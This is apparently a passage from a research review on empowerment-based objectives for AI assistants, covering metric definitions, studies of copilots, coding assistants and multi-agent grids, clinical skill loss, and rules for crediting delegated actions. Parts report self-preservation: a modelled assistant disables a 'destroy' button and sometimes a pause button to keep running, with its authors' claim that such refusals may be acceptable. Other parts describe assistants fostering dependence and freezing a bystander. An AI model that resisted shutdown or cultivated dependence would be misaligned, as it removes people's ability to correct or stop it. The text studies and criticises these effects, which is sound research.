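Landings clearly improved, but the stand-in doesn't show who was responsible. The random flights use the six thruster settings regardless of who selects them, so they measure how controllable the lander is, not how much of that control the player has. One simulated pilot in the same paper never touches the controls, so it has only one action and 0 bits of empowerment. It never landed alone, but it landed 9.7% of the time with the bonus-trained copilot, which was responsible for all of those landings.

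The human players said that the copilot steadied the lander but left them less control over the side thrusters. They rated their control at 4.7 out of 7 with this copilot and 3.6 with the other, but the difference was not significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions. When the researchers set the weight of the bonus too high, the copilot ignored the pilot and hovered.

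### From reachable states to actual behaviour

According to *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), the assistant in Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2022) maximises the number of choices available to another agent, which it calculates from that agent's states alone, leaving out its actions. This is simpler than calculating empowerment. However, Yang and colleagues point out that a state can stay accessible only because somebody else brings it about. If a robot puts the sixteen jars on the table one at a time in an order it chooses, all sixteen states occur, but the person has no say in which comes next and so has 0 bits of empowerment.

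*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) keeps the person's actions but uses only the ones they actually take. Its measure, effective empowerment, is

E(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ γᵗ × I(a_t; s⁺ | s_t) ]

Here π_H and π_R are the rules by which the person and the assistant choose their actions, s_t is the state at step t, and a_t is the person's action at that step. The later state s⁺ comes from a random moment in the future, with near moments more likely than distant ones. The sum runs over all steps, with discount factor γ, so the assistant also gets credit for leading the person towards situations in which they will have more influence.

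The main change from standard empowerment is that the formula doesn't take a maximum over the ways the person could act. Suppose an assistant brings any of sixteen jars on request, and the person asks for jar nine 90% of the time and splits the other 10% evenly among the remaining jars. Standard empowerment is 4 bits, because the person could spread their requests evenly over all sixteen. Effective empowerment for a single request is 0.86 bits. If the person always asks for jar nine, effective empowerment is 0 bits, even though the assistant would bring any other jar if asked.

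Myers and colleagues made this change because an assistant can observe how a person behaves now, but not how they would behave if they made full use of their options. The resulting quantity is easier to estimate but no longer measures what a person could do.

To estimate the score, the researchers trained neural networks to predict the future state with and without the person's latest action as an input. The assistant's reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the two predicted probabilities, much like the reward in Gregor and colleagues' skill-learning method.

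Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough horizon, the square root of effective empowerment is at most β/e times the person's average reward, where β again measures how reliably they choose. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees some minimum average reward. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states and that they tend to choose actions that actually serve their goal, so it doesn't cover somebody who trusts the labels on scrambled buttons.

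In the grid test with two blocks, the new method did about as well as AvE but learned more slowly. With five or more blocks it did much better, and AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Another test used Overcooked, a game in which two players cook together, with a program trained by imitation in place of the human. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 with the new assistant, 69 with a random one and 5 with AvE. In a second kitchen, the pair scored 72 with the new assistant and 59 with the random one, and in a third, 8.4 and 6.0.

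In one game, the assistant waited for the simulated human to put an onion into an empty pot, then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. Following the simulated human makes its choice of pot matter more, but may not be the quickest way to make soup. The tests used only simulated humans, and Myers and colleagues acknowledge that real people may behave differently.

### Accepted text

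*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies effective empowerment to programming. An assistant suggests the next piece of a program. The person accepts or rejects it and then types something of their own, or declares the program finished. These choices are the person's actions, and the state is the text so far.

The researchers wanted the assistant to fill in what anyone could predict and stop when the person has a decision to make. They decided where to stop with a threshold rule:

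i* = the largest i for which −log₂ π̂(next i tokens | text so far) < η

A token is a word or part of a word, π̂ is the probability that a language model gives to the tokens, and η (eta) is the threshold. Suppose the model gives the next four tokens probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The probability of the continuation is then 0.95 after one token, 0.86 after two, 0.77 after three and 0.23 after four. With η = 0.32, this probability has to stay above 0.80, so the suggestion ends after two tokens. With η = 4, it only has to stay above 1/16, so the suggestion includes all four tokens. Ellis and colleagues cut their training texts in this way and trained the assistant to produce the resulting pieces.

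The information an observer gains about the later text from seeing a token can't exceed their uncertainty about that token, so typing a token that everyone can guess carries almost no empowerment. But an unpredictable token doesn't necessarily matter. For example, a variable's name may be hard to guess and make no difference to what the program does.

The method treats the training text as a record of what a human chose to write, but in these experiments a language model, Gemma, wrote it while attempting 4,138 problems from a programming competition site. A language model also played the human in the main evaluations, on 554 further problems. When Gemma played the human, programs passed all their tests 17% to 18% of the time with the new assistants, depending on the model behind them, and at most 10% with any alternative. When a larger Llama model played the human, the new assistants reached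 22% to 28%, and the best alternatives 17% to 20%.

The 2025 abstract claims an average improvement of 192% over an assistant trained on suggestions of fixed length. Only the most favourable pair of results, 28.2% against 9.7%, gives an improvement close to that. Averaged over the three assistant models, the improvement over that baseline was about 117% with Gemma as the human and 98% with Llama. The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also titled *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, omits the claim from its abstract.

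Ellis and colleagues also report a pass rate that falls with every token the human has to read or write, with writing weighted five times as heavily as reading. By this measure, an assistant does better if it writes more of a correct program itself. This is a reasonable measure of convenience, but it treats the human's own writing as something to reduce.

The study with real people had 18 participants. Each spent 25 minutes on a programming problem alone, then 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants. One used the threshold rule, and the other was an untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Fourteen participants said they would enjoy the threshold assistant more. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's. It made fewer suggestions per person (about 208, compared with 333), so participants accepted fewer in total (roughly 17, compared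 with 21). Its suggestions were also about half as long, so participants probably wrote more of the program themselves. Ellis and colleagues do not report how many people solved the problem.

Whether accepted text counts as written by the person depends on which actions the modeller includes in the action set. Pressing a key to accept a suggestion is plainly the person's action, but it is a choice between two options, so it gives an observer at most 1 bit of information. The words came from the assistant, and the threshold η limits how much uncertainty they can resolve. In the simulations η was 0.32, so a training suggestion resolves at most 0.32 bits. In the human study η was 4, so a suggestion could resolve up to 4 bits, as much as a choice among sixteen equally likely options. If a modeller listed "write this line" as the person's action, the person would also get credit for those 4 bits.

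A programmer who reads a suggestion before accepting it has intentionally put those words in the program. One who accepts without reading is much closer to Ludwig's investor, who did not intentionally choose the shares that the manager picked. The study gives some evidence that participants often accepted suggestions provisionally. For every suggestion they accepted from the threshold assistant, they later deleted 9.6 characters on average, compared with 12.9 for the other assistant. These are 22% and 16% of the average suggestion's length, so the threshold assistant did worse by that measure, unless the suggestions people accepted were unusually long. It seems best to count accepting, rejecting, typing and deleting as the person's actions, and to treat the text as an outcome.

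### A bystander's next move

An assistant can raise one person's empowerment score by lowering someone else's. Yang and colleagues put three simulated agents on a 5 × 5 grid: a user, an assistant trained to help the user, and a bystander with its own goals. The assistant can move the boxes that block the way. The bystander's loss is its empowerment when the assistant moves at random minus its empowerment with the trained assistant.

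The bystander's actions are single moves. For each possible move, the program simulates three steps in which all later moves, and all moves by the other agents, are random. It then calculates how much the bystander's final position reveals about the first move, with every first move equally likely. The definition in the same paper instead covers a sequence of moves and uses the trained assistant's policy. The simpler calculation can detect a box that the assistant has left in the bystander's path, but not that the assistant has learned to block the bystander whenever they come near, because the simulated assistant moves at random.

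The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of assistant ability. They compared an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment with one that inferred the user's goal and helped them reach it. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximising empowerment | Inferring the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
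| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The assistant's aim made a significant difference only at the two highest levels of ability. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because the bystander's movements interfered with its plans for the user. The other assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander, because it already assumed that the bystander moved at random when it estimated the user's empowerment.

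Some of the harm came from where the assistant stood. In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stayed on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no reason to go there.

In the corner case, whether the trained assistant looks harmful depends on the baseline. It looks harmful compared with a random assistant, which sometimes moves the box by accident, but it leaves the trapped bystander no worse off than having no assistant. The rates are good evidence that the effect exists and depends on the assistant's aim, but not of how common it would be elsewhere, because the program that generates the layouts looks for places where boxes can trap the user.

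In a separate set of 110 layouts, an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 106. An assistant trained on the sum of both scores raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and did not change it significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals.

### Messages sent on a user's behalf

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied real conversations with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. In their framework, a person is disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. The framework doesn't count the person's options. A footnote extends "actions" to those taken on the person's behalf. In their example, someone who wants to protect a forest asks an AI to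 draft a public comment, and the draft fails to express that view. The person could still write a better comment, but the one that was sent didn't fit their values.

This is close to the endorsement test, although it refers to lasting values rather than the desire behind a single action. It also separates disempowerment from losing options. A user who sends a message written by an AI could have edited it or sent nothing, so their empowerment may be as high as before.

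Transcripts rarely show a user's values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion. A conversation has action distortion potential, in their terms, when the user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values, whether or not the result fits those values. One AI model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The sample was 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025.

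Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations had severe action distortion potential, in which a user hands over many decisions in different areas of life. The most common pattern among moderate and severe cases was complete scripting, where users asked what to say to a partner or an employer and the AI supplied the exact words. Counting all three kinds of distortion, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

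The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, and found them in 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,600. In these, a user seemed to have acted against their own values with the AI's help. Some users sent a message the AI had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for action distortion got higher approval than average, while those with signs of actual distortion got much lower approval. People may therefore like handing over a decision until they see the results.

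These rates are rough. The 0.018% figure would be too low if some users who regret a message never return to the conversation to say so. The AI's ratings could also be too high. More than 95% of them fell within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale the AI could still rate a mild case as moderate and stay within that margin. The study covers one company's assistant and analyzes each conversation separately, so it can't track users from week to week.

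Sharma and colleagues count a lost skill as disempowering only if the person needs it to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to them or to act on their values. By this definition, somebody who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS, which is their example, is not disempowered. Under a measure of options, the same person has lost an action whenever the GPS fails.

### What people could do without the assistant

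Neither experiment with real people tested them alone after they had used an assistant. Du and colleagues' participants practised first, then played only with copilots, and the paper gives no landing rate for people flying alone. Ellis and colleagues' participants worked alone before they saw either assistant, so their unaided attempt can't show what they learned or forgot from using the assistants. They also worked on the same problem three times, which would make it hard to separate the assistants' help from the effect of practice.

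The simulations can't settle this question either. Yang and colleagues kept the user's and the bystander's rules of behaviour fixed, so neither could lose a skill. Myers and colleagues report no test of the simulated person after removing the assistant. Sharma and colleagues observed users only while they were talking to the AI.

None of these five studies compared a real person's scores with and without help, or calculated either score from that person's own action set. A study could do this by having people solve a new problem alone after working with an assistant, then comparing them with a control group that had practised for the same time without help. This would show whether people had more, fewer or the same number of actions of their own after using the assistant.

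| Study | What counted as the person's actions | Basis of the score | What this left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Steps on a grid; six thruster settings | Number of end states; variance of ten random flights | Whether the player or the copilot was in control |
| Franzmeyer and colleagues | None | Choices available, calculated from states | Who brings each state about |
| Myers and colleagues | Moves that a simulated person actually makes | How much each move improves a prediction of later states | Options the person has but doesn't use |
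| Ellis and colleagues | Accepting, rejecting and typing text | How predictable a language model finds the text | Whether an unpredictable choice matters |
| Yang and colleagues | A simulated bystander's next move | Three-step simulations with random moves by everyone else | Longer plans, and how the trained assistant would respond |
| Sharma and colleagues | What users do and what others do on their behalf | An AI model's rating of each conversation | How many options users have |

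## When handing over decisions scores as a gain

In the room with sixteen jars, an obedient assistant raises the person's score from 2 bits to 4. Suppose the person then finds it easier to ask than to reach, gets out of practice, and after a year can reach only one of the four jars they used to fetch alone. All sixteen commands still work, so the score is still 4 bits. An assistant built to maximise the score would have no incentive to prevent this, and might even have one to encourage it.

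The argument behind this worry has five steps:

1. The score includes whatever the AI does at the person's request.
2. An AI can offer more outcomes than the person can reach alone.
3. People who rely on the AI may lose some of their own abilities.
4. The score doesn't fall when they do, as long as the AI obeys.
5. An AI that maximises the score can therefore favour arrangements that leave people dependent on it.

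### Credit for delegated work

Both measures count the AI's work because they treat its policy as part of how the world responds to the person. Refusing credit for anything somebody else does would block the argument, but it would exclude too much. A patient who can't cure an infection alone has one outcome and 0 bits. If a doctor will treat them on request, they can choose to recover or stay ill, which makes two outcomes and 1 bit. Without credit for delegated work, the patient would score 0 bits with or without the doctor. Likewise, a car would add nothing to the score of someone who otherwise has to walk.

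Delegating also frees people to do more themselves. Suppose someone has two hours in the evening and can spend each on any of four activities, but cooking takes up one hour. They have four possible evenings, or 2 bits. If a robot cooks, they have sixteen, or 4 bits. The robot only makes dinner, and the person does everything else themselves.

Crediting a person for delegated work is therefore reasonable, but the credit is only as accurate as the model of the assistant. Suppose a modeller assumes that the assistant always obeys, and so credits the person with 4 bits. If the assistant obeys only 40% of the time and otherwise does nothing useful, the person's capability-based power is log₂(16 × 0.4²) = 1.36 bits, less than the person had alone. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues similarly warn that their results apply to a real human only as far as their model of that person is accurate.

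An assistant that calculates the score itself has to predict its own future behaviour. If it wrongly predicts that it will obey, it will overestimate the person's power and choose its actions based on that overestimate. Designers also don't always intend the assistant to obey perfectly. Heitzig and Potham's assistant asks for confirmation before it carries out some orders, and it can disable some of the person's buttons.

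### How reliable the AI has to be

Compare a person who does everything alone with one who does everything by asking. The first can reliably reach four outcomes. The second has N commands, each of which works with probability q. To keep the sum simple, assume that a failed command attains no goal. With ζ = 2, asking gives log₂(N × q²) bits, so it scores higher when

N × q² > 4

With sixteen commands, this requires the AI to obey more than half the time. With sixty-four, a quarter is enough.

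Empowerment gives a similar result. If an observer can see when a command has failed, but not which command it was, a choice of N commands has a capacity of q × log₂ N bits, where q is the probability that the AI obeys. The table shows how often the AI must obey to give the person who asks the same 2 bits as the person who works alone.

| Commands | Capability-based power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
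| 16 | 50% | 50% |
| 64 | 25% | 33% |
| 256 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 1,024 | 6.25% | 20% |

In the last row, someone whose commands fail fifteen times in sixteen has as much capability-based power as someone who can do four things reliably. Few people would swap the second position for the first. A larger ζ gives more weight to reliability but doesn't remove the problem. At ζ = 3, the person with 1,024 commands needs the AI to obey 16% of the time to match the person with four, and that percentage still falls towards zero as the number of commands grows.

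The assumption about failed commands makes little difference in this example. If a failure leaves the present jar on the table, a person who wanted that jar still gets it, and sixteen commands need to work only 45% of the time. The figure is 47% if a failure brings one of the sixteen jars at random, and 29% if the person can ask twice with no penalty for delay. The assumption is too generous to the AI when failures do damage. If an assistant smashes a jar whenever it misunderstands a request, the person has fewer jars to choose from later, and a calculation for a single request leaves out that loss.

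The thresholds apply only when the person has to ask the AI for things they used to do themselves. A person who can still reach four jars and can also ask for the other twelve has a sum of 4 + 12q², which is more than 4 however rarely the AI obeys. So an assistant that only adds options never lowers the score in this room. The thresholds would matter if, for instance, the assistant moved all the jars into a cupboard that only it can open. If it then brought the right jar more than half the time, the person would score higher than before they had an assistant.

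Whether an AI can offer more outcomes than a person reaches alone depends partly on how the modeller counts outcomes. Suppose each jar can face any of four ways on the table. The sixteen commands become sixty-four, but the person's four reaches become sixteen, and the threshold goes back to 50%. It drops to 25% only if the assistant can turn the jars and the person can't.

People's mistakes also limit the gain from handing over decisions. The error-prone person with the jars had less capability-based power with sixteen jars in reach than with four, and the same would be true with an obedient assistant if they made the same mistakes in their requests. This limit doesn't apply to standard empowerment, and an assistant could avoid it by arranging the options well.

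### Evidence on skill loss

The third step is a claim about people, and the best evidence for it comes from colonoscopy. During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and removes them. Hospitals judge endoscopists by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Some hospitals now use AI systems that help detect growths during the examination.

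*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly tested whether clinicians perform worse without AI after getting used to it. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) used records from four endoscopy centres in Poland to compare the three months before each introduced AI with the three months after, counting only examinations done without AI. The 19 endoscopists, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of the original rate.

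The study had no randomised control group, so other changes during those months may have affected the result. *Augmentation or erosion?* mentions seasonal variation, longer trends and a different mix of patients. The mix could matter a great deal, because the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones, and 1.8 times as high in men as in women, according to figures reported by HMP Global Learning Network. After the researchers adjusted for such differences, exposure to AI was still associated with about 31% lower odds of finding an adenoma.

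Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the drop in unaided detection. The researchers stress the limits of an observational design, according to the media release on Scimex, and conclude only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" unaided detection.

Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have stopped looking as carefully once they expected the AI to help. That would be just as bad for the patients, but it would matter less for the doctors' action sets over a longer horizon, because people can regain attention faster than they can relearn a skill.

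Other studies suggest the opposite. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared endoscopists who had trained with AI with others who had trained without it. The AI-trained group did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies, though the study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's results "a reassuring signal". These findings don't necessarily conflict with the Polish ones. A beginner may learn what an adenoma looks like by watching the AI find them, while an expert has less to learn from it and more skill to lose. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* describes the evidence for both effects as scarce.

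Aided and unaided performance can move in opposite directions. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* covers 17,604 colonoscopies. Doctors found adenomas in 29.5% of examinations with AI and 27.3% of those without. The gain came mainly from very small growths, and AI did not significantly change how often doctors found advanced adenomas.

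Suppose both effects occurred at one hospital, with detection rising by 2.2 points with AI and falling by 6 points without it. The hospital would still find adenomas in more patients overall unless it did more than 27% of its examinations without AI. If it measured only the examinations with AI, it would see the gain but not the loss.

The evidence supports "may lose" but not "will lose", and it gives little indication of how large the loss is or how long it lasts. The weaker claim is enough for the argument, because the argument is about what an assistant would do if the loss occurred.

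### What the score leaves out

When the person loses three of their four reaches, their unaided score drops from 2 bits to 0, but an assistant that always obeys keeps the aided score at 4. With a less reliable assistant, part of the loss appears in the aided score. If commands work 90% of the time, the aided score is 3.78 bits for a person who has kept all four reaches and 3.72 for one who has kept only one. If commands work half the time, the scores are 2.81 and 2.25. The loss is therefore hardest to see when the assistant works well, which is also when people are most likely to rely on it.

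Monitoring a deployed system wouldn't necessarily reveal the loss either. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose tracking the power that users retain with two figures from records of their interactions with the system: how often people achieve their goal, and how often they would achieve it by chance. In the room with the jars, the first figure stays at 100% and the second at one in sixteen, whether the person can reach four jars without help or only one. The method could detect the loss if the records included periods without the assistant.

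Losing a single skill may not matter if the replacement is very dependable. If the assistant really will bring any jar for the rest of the person's life, they have lost nothing they need. People have given up many skills on similar grounds, such as candle-making, and few regret it. The loss matters more when one system replaces many skills for many people. If it fails, they all lose those abilities at once and cannot help one another, just as neighbours could not offer lifts if every car in town broke down on the same morning.

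Heitzig and Potham accept that their objective doesn't fully deal with this. They list protection against dependence and system failure among the behaviours that would need additional changes, such as making the assistant assume it may break down.

### An assistant with a reason to be needed

An assistant can make people dependent without having that as a goal. If it always obeys, a person's empowerment score is the same whether or not they stay in practice, so a tiny advantage for either outcome is enough to decide what the assistant does.

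Suppose each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. The assistant can fetch any jar in one step, while the person needs two steps to reach one of the four nearby jars. If the assistant fetches everything, capability-based power is log₂(16 × 0.99²) = 3.971 bits. If it leaves the four nearby jars to the person, who then stays in practice, the score is log₂(12 × 0.99² + 4 × 0.99⁴) = 3.964 bits. An assistant that strictly maximises this score would fetch everything to gain 0.007 bits, and the person would lose the 2 bits they have without help.

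Heitzig and Potham's assistant chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(β × score), so it doesn't always take the highest-scoring one. β now measures how strongly the assistant maximises. With β = 1, it would choose between these two arrangements almost evenly. β would have to be about 140 for it to choose fetching everything twice as often as the other arrangement. Heitzig and Potham recommend soft maximisation partly because their measure will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power. Soft maximisation limits the harm from small errors in the score, but not from large ones.

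The assistant would also have a reason to keep itself running. Heitzig and Potham examine this with a two-part model. In one part, a person pursues ordinary goals, with power y while the assistant is active and a lower power x while it isn't. In the other, the assistant decides whether to enable a pause button and a destroy button. The person can undo a pause but not destruction. Pausing and destroying the assistant count among the person's possible goals, so a working pause button adds 1 bit to the person's power and the two buttons together add 2. The assistant expects the person to pause it with probability p and destroy it with probability q at each opportunity.

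For most combinations of these values, the assistant disables the destroy button. This gives up the small amount of power that the button provides, because destroying the assistant would permanently remove its help. The assistant leaves the pause button enabled unless p, q or the difference between y and x is too large.

In the numerical example, power is 100 with the assistant's help and 90 without it, and the assistant discounts the future by 1% per step. If q isn't negligible, the assistant leaves the pause button on when p is below about 1/11, and disables the destroy button. The formula in the proof suggests that, for somebody who hardly ever pauses the assistant, q is negligible when it is below about one in a thousand per step.

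Dependence makes an assistant harder to switch off, because the assistant expects a pause to do more harm when people can do less alone. If the person lost some abilities and their power without help fell from 90 to 80, the same formula would have the assistant disable the pause button once p passed about 4% instead of 9%.

The exact thresholds are not very reliable. Heitzig and Potham's general definition makes the penalty for a moment with I bits of power proportional to 2^(−I) when the weights in the formula multiply to 1, but the proof uses 1/I. Under the general definition, a drop from 100 bits to 90 increases the penalty about a thousandfold, and the assistant would disable the pause button if p were above about 0.1%. If 100 and 90 were numbers of attainable goals, the assistant's help would add only 0.15 bits, and it would always leave the pause button on. On either reading, the assistant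 still disables the destroy button unless the chance that the person will press it is well under 1% per step.

A more serious limitation is that p and q are fixed, so the modelled person presses the buttons at the same rate however well or badly the assistant is working. Real people mostly want an off switch for when the assistant is causing harm. The model has no state in which the assistant is harmful, so destroying it can only reduce the person's power over their ordinary goals.

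Heitzig and Potham openly list self-protection among the behaviours they expect, along with sometimes refusing to be paused, and they call for independent testing of the whole approach. But they say it is unclear whether such refusals are undesirable, because the assistant refuses only when doing so increases human power, as measured by their objective. This defence depends on the measure being sound. If the score includes everything the assistant does on request and leaves out what people have forgotten how to do, a refusal can raise the score and still be bad for people.

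### Empowerment or agency as the aim

Some supporters of human empowerment think it could be almost the whole aim of an advanced AI system. They argue that because money, knowledge, health and allies are useful for nearly any long-term goal, an AI that increased people's empowerment would help them with whatever they wanted, including things they might come to want only decades later. The AI wouldn't need a detailed model of human values, because it could work out what a selfish, far-sighted agent would do to increase its own options and then do the same for a person.

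This suggests a reply to the worry about dependence. A far-sighted agent wouldn't let its own abilities lapse just because it currently had a good helper, so an AI that took the person's place in this way would keep the person in practice. The reply works only if the AI shares the person's uncertainty about whether it will go on obeying. An AI that predicts its own behaviour may treat its obedience as certain, and would then see no reason to maintain the person's skills as a precaution.

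Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) take the opposing view in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, arguing that AI systems can reduce people's agency even when they do exactly what people intend. They consider intentions a poor standard because AI systems can change them. One easy way for a system to satisfy people's preferences is to make those preferences simpler and more predictable. A person who follows its recommendations may gradually stop considering the alternatives while still feeling in control, even if the system doesn't seek power for itself.

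Mitelut and colleagues illustrate this with simulated learners that receive recommendations from an AI. Even truthful, non-coercive systems could reduce the learners' agency by amplifying chance biases. In simulations where the AI could affect people's values, it changed those values drastically even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. These simulations show that the mechanism is possible, but not how strong it is in real people, because the results depend on how the researchers modelled learning.

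Standard empowerment would miss this kind of loss too, because someone who accepts the same recommendation every day could still ask for something else. Effective empowerment would fall, but it would fall just as much for someone who had thought carefully and settled on a favourite.

Mitelut and colleagues conclude that designers should make preserving agency a goal separate from the system's other goals. This is sensible, but designers would still have to decide which actions count as the person's own. If the separate goal were the person's aided empowerment, the assistant could satisfy it by obeying while the person's own abilities declined. The goal has to refer to something that the AI's help can't substitute for, such as what people can still do without that help.

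They also want AI systems, rather than humans, to do more of the judging of how an interaction will affect agency. Advanced systems might well be better at predicting this, but people would then be letting AI decide which decisions they should keep.

### Kinds of disempowerment

Whether the person who can now reach only one jar has been disempowered depends on what "disempowered" means. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. Domination is being subject to someone's illegitimate power. Incapacitation is losing the capacity to build a good life from day to day, for instance by losing access to food, shelter or friends. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation.

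Bales also separates power over others from the power to do things. If one party has illegitimate power over another, the second is disempowered by definition. But one person's power to do things can grow without reducing anyone else's. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer may become rich, but the patients gain as well. So an assistant that can do far more than its user hasn't necessarily taken anything from them. Heitzig and Potham expect that their own assistant might gain more power than it gives to people, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. They consider it debatable whether this is a problem if people's power increases too.

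By these definitions, the person with sixteen working commands and one working reach isn't incapacitated. They can get everything in the room, so 4 bits fairly describes their situation today. But they would become incapacitated if the assistant stopped, and the aided score doesn't show how much they would lose.

Whether the assistant dominates the person is less clear. Like Pettit's kindly master, an assistant that could withhold fifteen of the sixteen jars has a good deal of power over a person who needs them, even if it never uses that power. It also has more power than it had when the person could reach four jars. Whether that power is illegitimate depends partly on whether the assistant has to take the person's interests into account. Bales concentrates on domination that AI systems actively exercise, and an obedient assistant isn't exercising any.

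One person's score can't show disenfranchisement. Suppose a million people each have a room and an assistant that brings any jar they name, but AI systems decide which sixteen jars go on everyone's shelves. Each person scores the maximum of 4 bits, even though none of them has any say in what the jars contain.

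## Rules for counting AI-mediated actions

Someone who can reach only one jar but can give an assistant sixteen working commands scores 4 bits if the modeller counts the assistant's help and 0 bits if not. The modeller could treat that help in at least four other ways. Of the six rules below, two are published, one adapts a published rule, and three are constructed for comparison.

- **Request rule:** count everything the AI would do if the person asked. This is the published formula of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, which averages the AI's behaviour into the effects of the person's actions.
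- **Removal rule (constructed):** count only what the person could still do if the AI disappeared.
- **Failure allowance:** count the AI's help, but assume that the AI sometimes breaks down or turns against the person. Heitzig and Potham published this in an appendix to their 2026 paper.
- **Commitment rule:** count only what the AI has bound itself to do, and otherwise assume the worst. This is a stricter form of a rule in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper.
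- **Stopping rule (constructed):** count only effects that the person can foresee and stop. It extends Frankfurt's guidance test to things an AI does.
- **Two-score rule (constructed):** report the unaided and aided scores separately.

### Three cases

A woman wears a prosthetic arm whose software reads signals from her muscles. She can do any of eight kitchen tasks next, two of which need only one hand. The software never changes, and the arm stops when she relaxes.

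By asking a coding assistant, a programmer can have any of 64 programs working by evening, including four she could write alone. The assistant can't touch her files, but nothing requires it to write what she asks for. She has time to check 16 of the 64 programs before they run.

A man tells an AI to look after his affairs for a month. This involves ten yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to renew an insurance policy. He could deal with three on his own, and the other seven would stay as they were. The AI would follow an instruction about any of the ten, but he gives none after his first broad request. It asks him before acting on two of the decisions. It has full access to his accounts, with no binding limits.

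The table gives each person's score in bits. The man's score applies after he has made his request. The failure allowance is based on each AI being unavailable 5% of the time, during which people keep the abilities they have without it.

| Rule | Prosthetic arm | Coding assistant | AI managing affairs | Where the rule errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 3 | 6 | 10 | Misses lost skills and instructions the person would never think to give |
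| Removal | 1 | 2 | 3 | Treats dependable help as worthless |
| Failure allowance | 2.80 | 5.19 | 7.12 | Depends on a guess about how often and how long the AI fails |
| Commitment | 3 | 2 | 0 | Ignores help that is reliable but not guaranteed |
| Stopping | 3 | 4 | 2 | Excludes things people gladly leave to others |
| Two-score | 1 and 3 | 2 and 6 | 3 and 10 | Doesn't settle how to trade one score against the other |

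The rules mostly agree about the arm and disagree most about the man's affairs, where the scores run from 0 to 10 bits.

### Counting requests, or removing the AI

Under the request rule, the man scores 10 bits because he could still give the AI an instruction about each decision. He would get the same score whether he gave all ten instructions every month or never thought about his affairs again. If the AI took no instructions after the first and he couldn't take the decisions back, he would score 0, because nothing he did would change the outcome and the rule doesn't credit him with the AI's decisions themselves.

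He can only give instructions about decisions he knows of. Suppose he knows of four of the ten, and the AI decides the other six itself. His capability-based power is then 4 bits if the model of his behaviour accounts for what he doesn't know. His empowerment is still 10 bits, for the same reason that it counts opening a lock even when the person doesn't know the code.

The removal rule avoids both problems, but it gives the woman with the prosthetic arm the score she would have without it. An assistant that maximised this score would have no reason to fetch anything, because fetching a jar doesn't make the person more capable once the assistant has gone.

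An AI rewarded under the removal rule would have a reason to make lasting changes. Heitzig and Potham (2025) simulated a person behind a locked door on a small grid, with a robot that didn't know where the person wanted to go. The robot's reward depended on the person's power to reach every open cell. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The door would stay open if somebody then removed the robot, so the removal rule counts this help in full.

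A modeller also has to decide how long after the removal to measure. The man can handle three decisions this month, but within a year he could hire an accountant and have all ten handled again. The removal rule makes most sense over a period too short for him to find a replacement.

### Allowing for failure

Heitzig and Potham suggest that an assistant should plan as if it might stop working at any step, temporarily or permanently, and do nothing from then on. They expect this to discourage it from making people too dependent on its presence. Whether it does depends on how the assistant weighs good periods against bad ones. Their formula for long-term power is

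L = −log₂ E[ (Σ γᵗ × 2^(−ηP))^ρ ]

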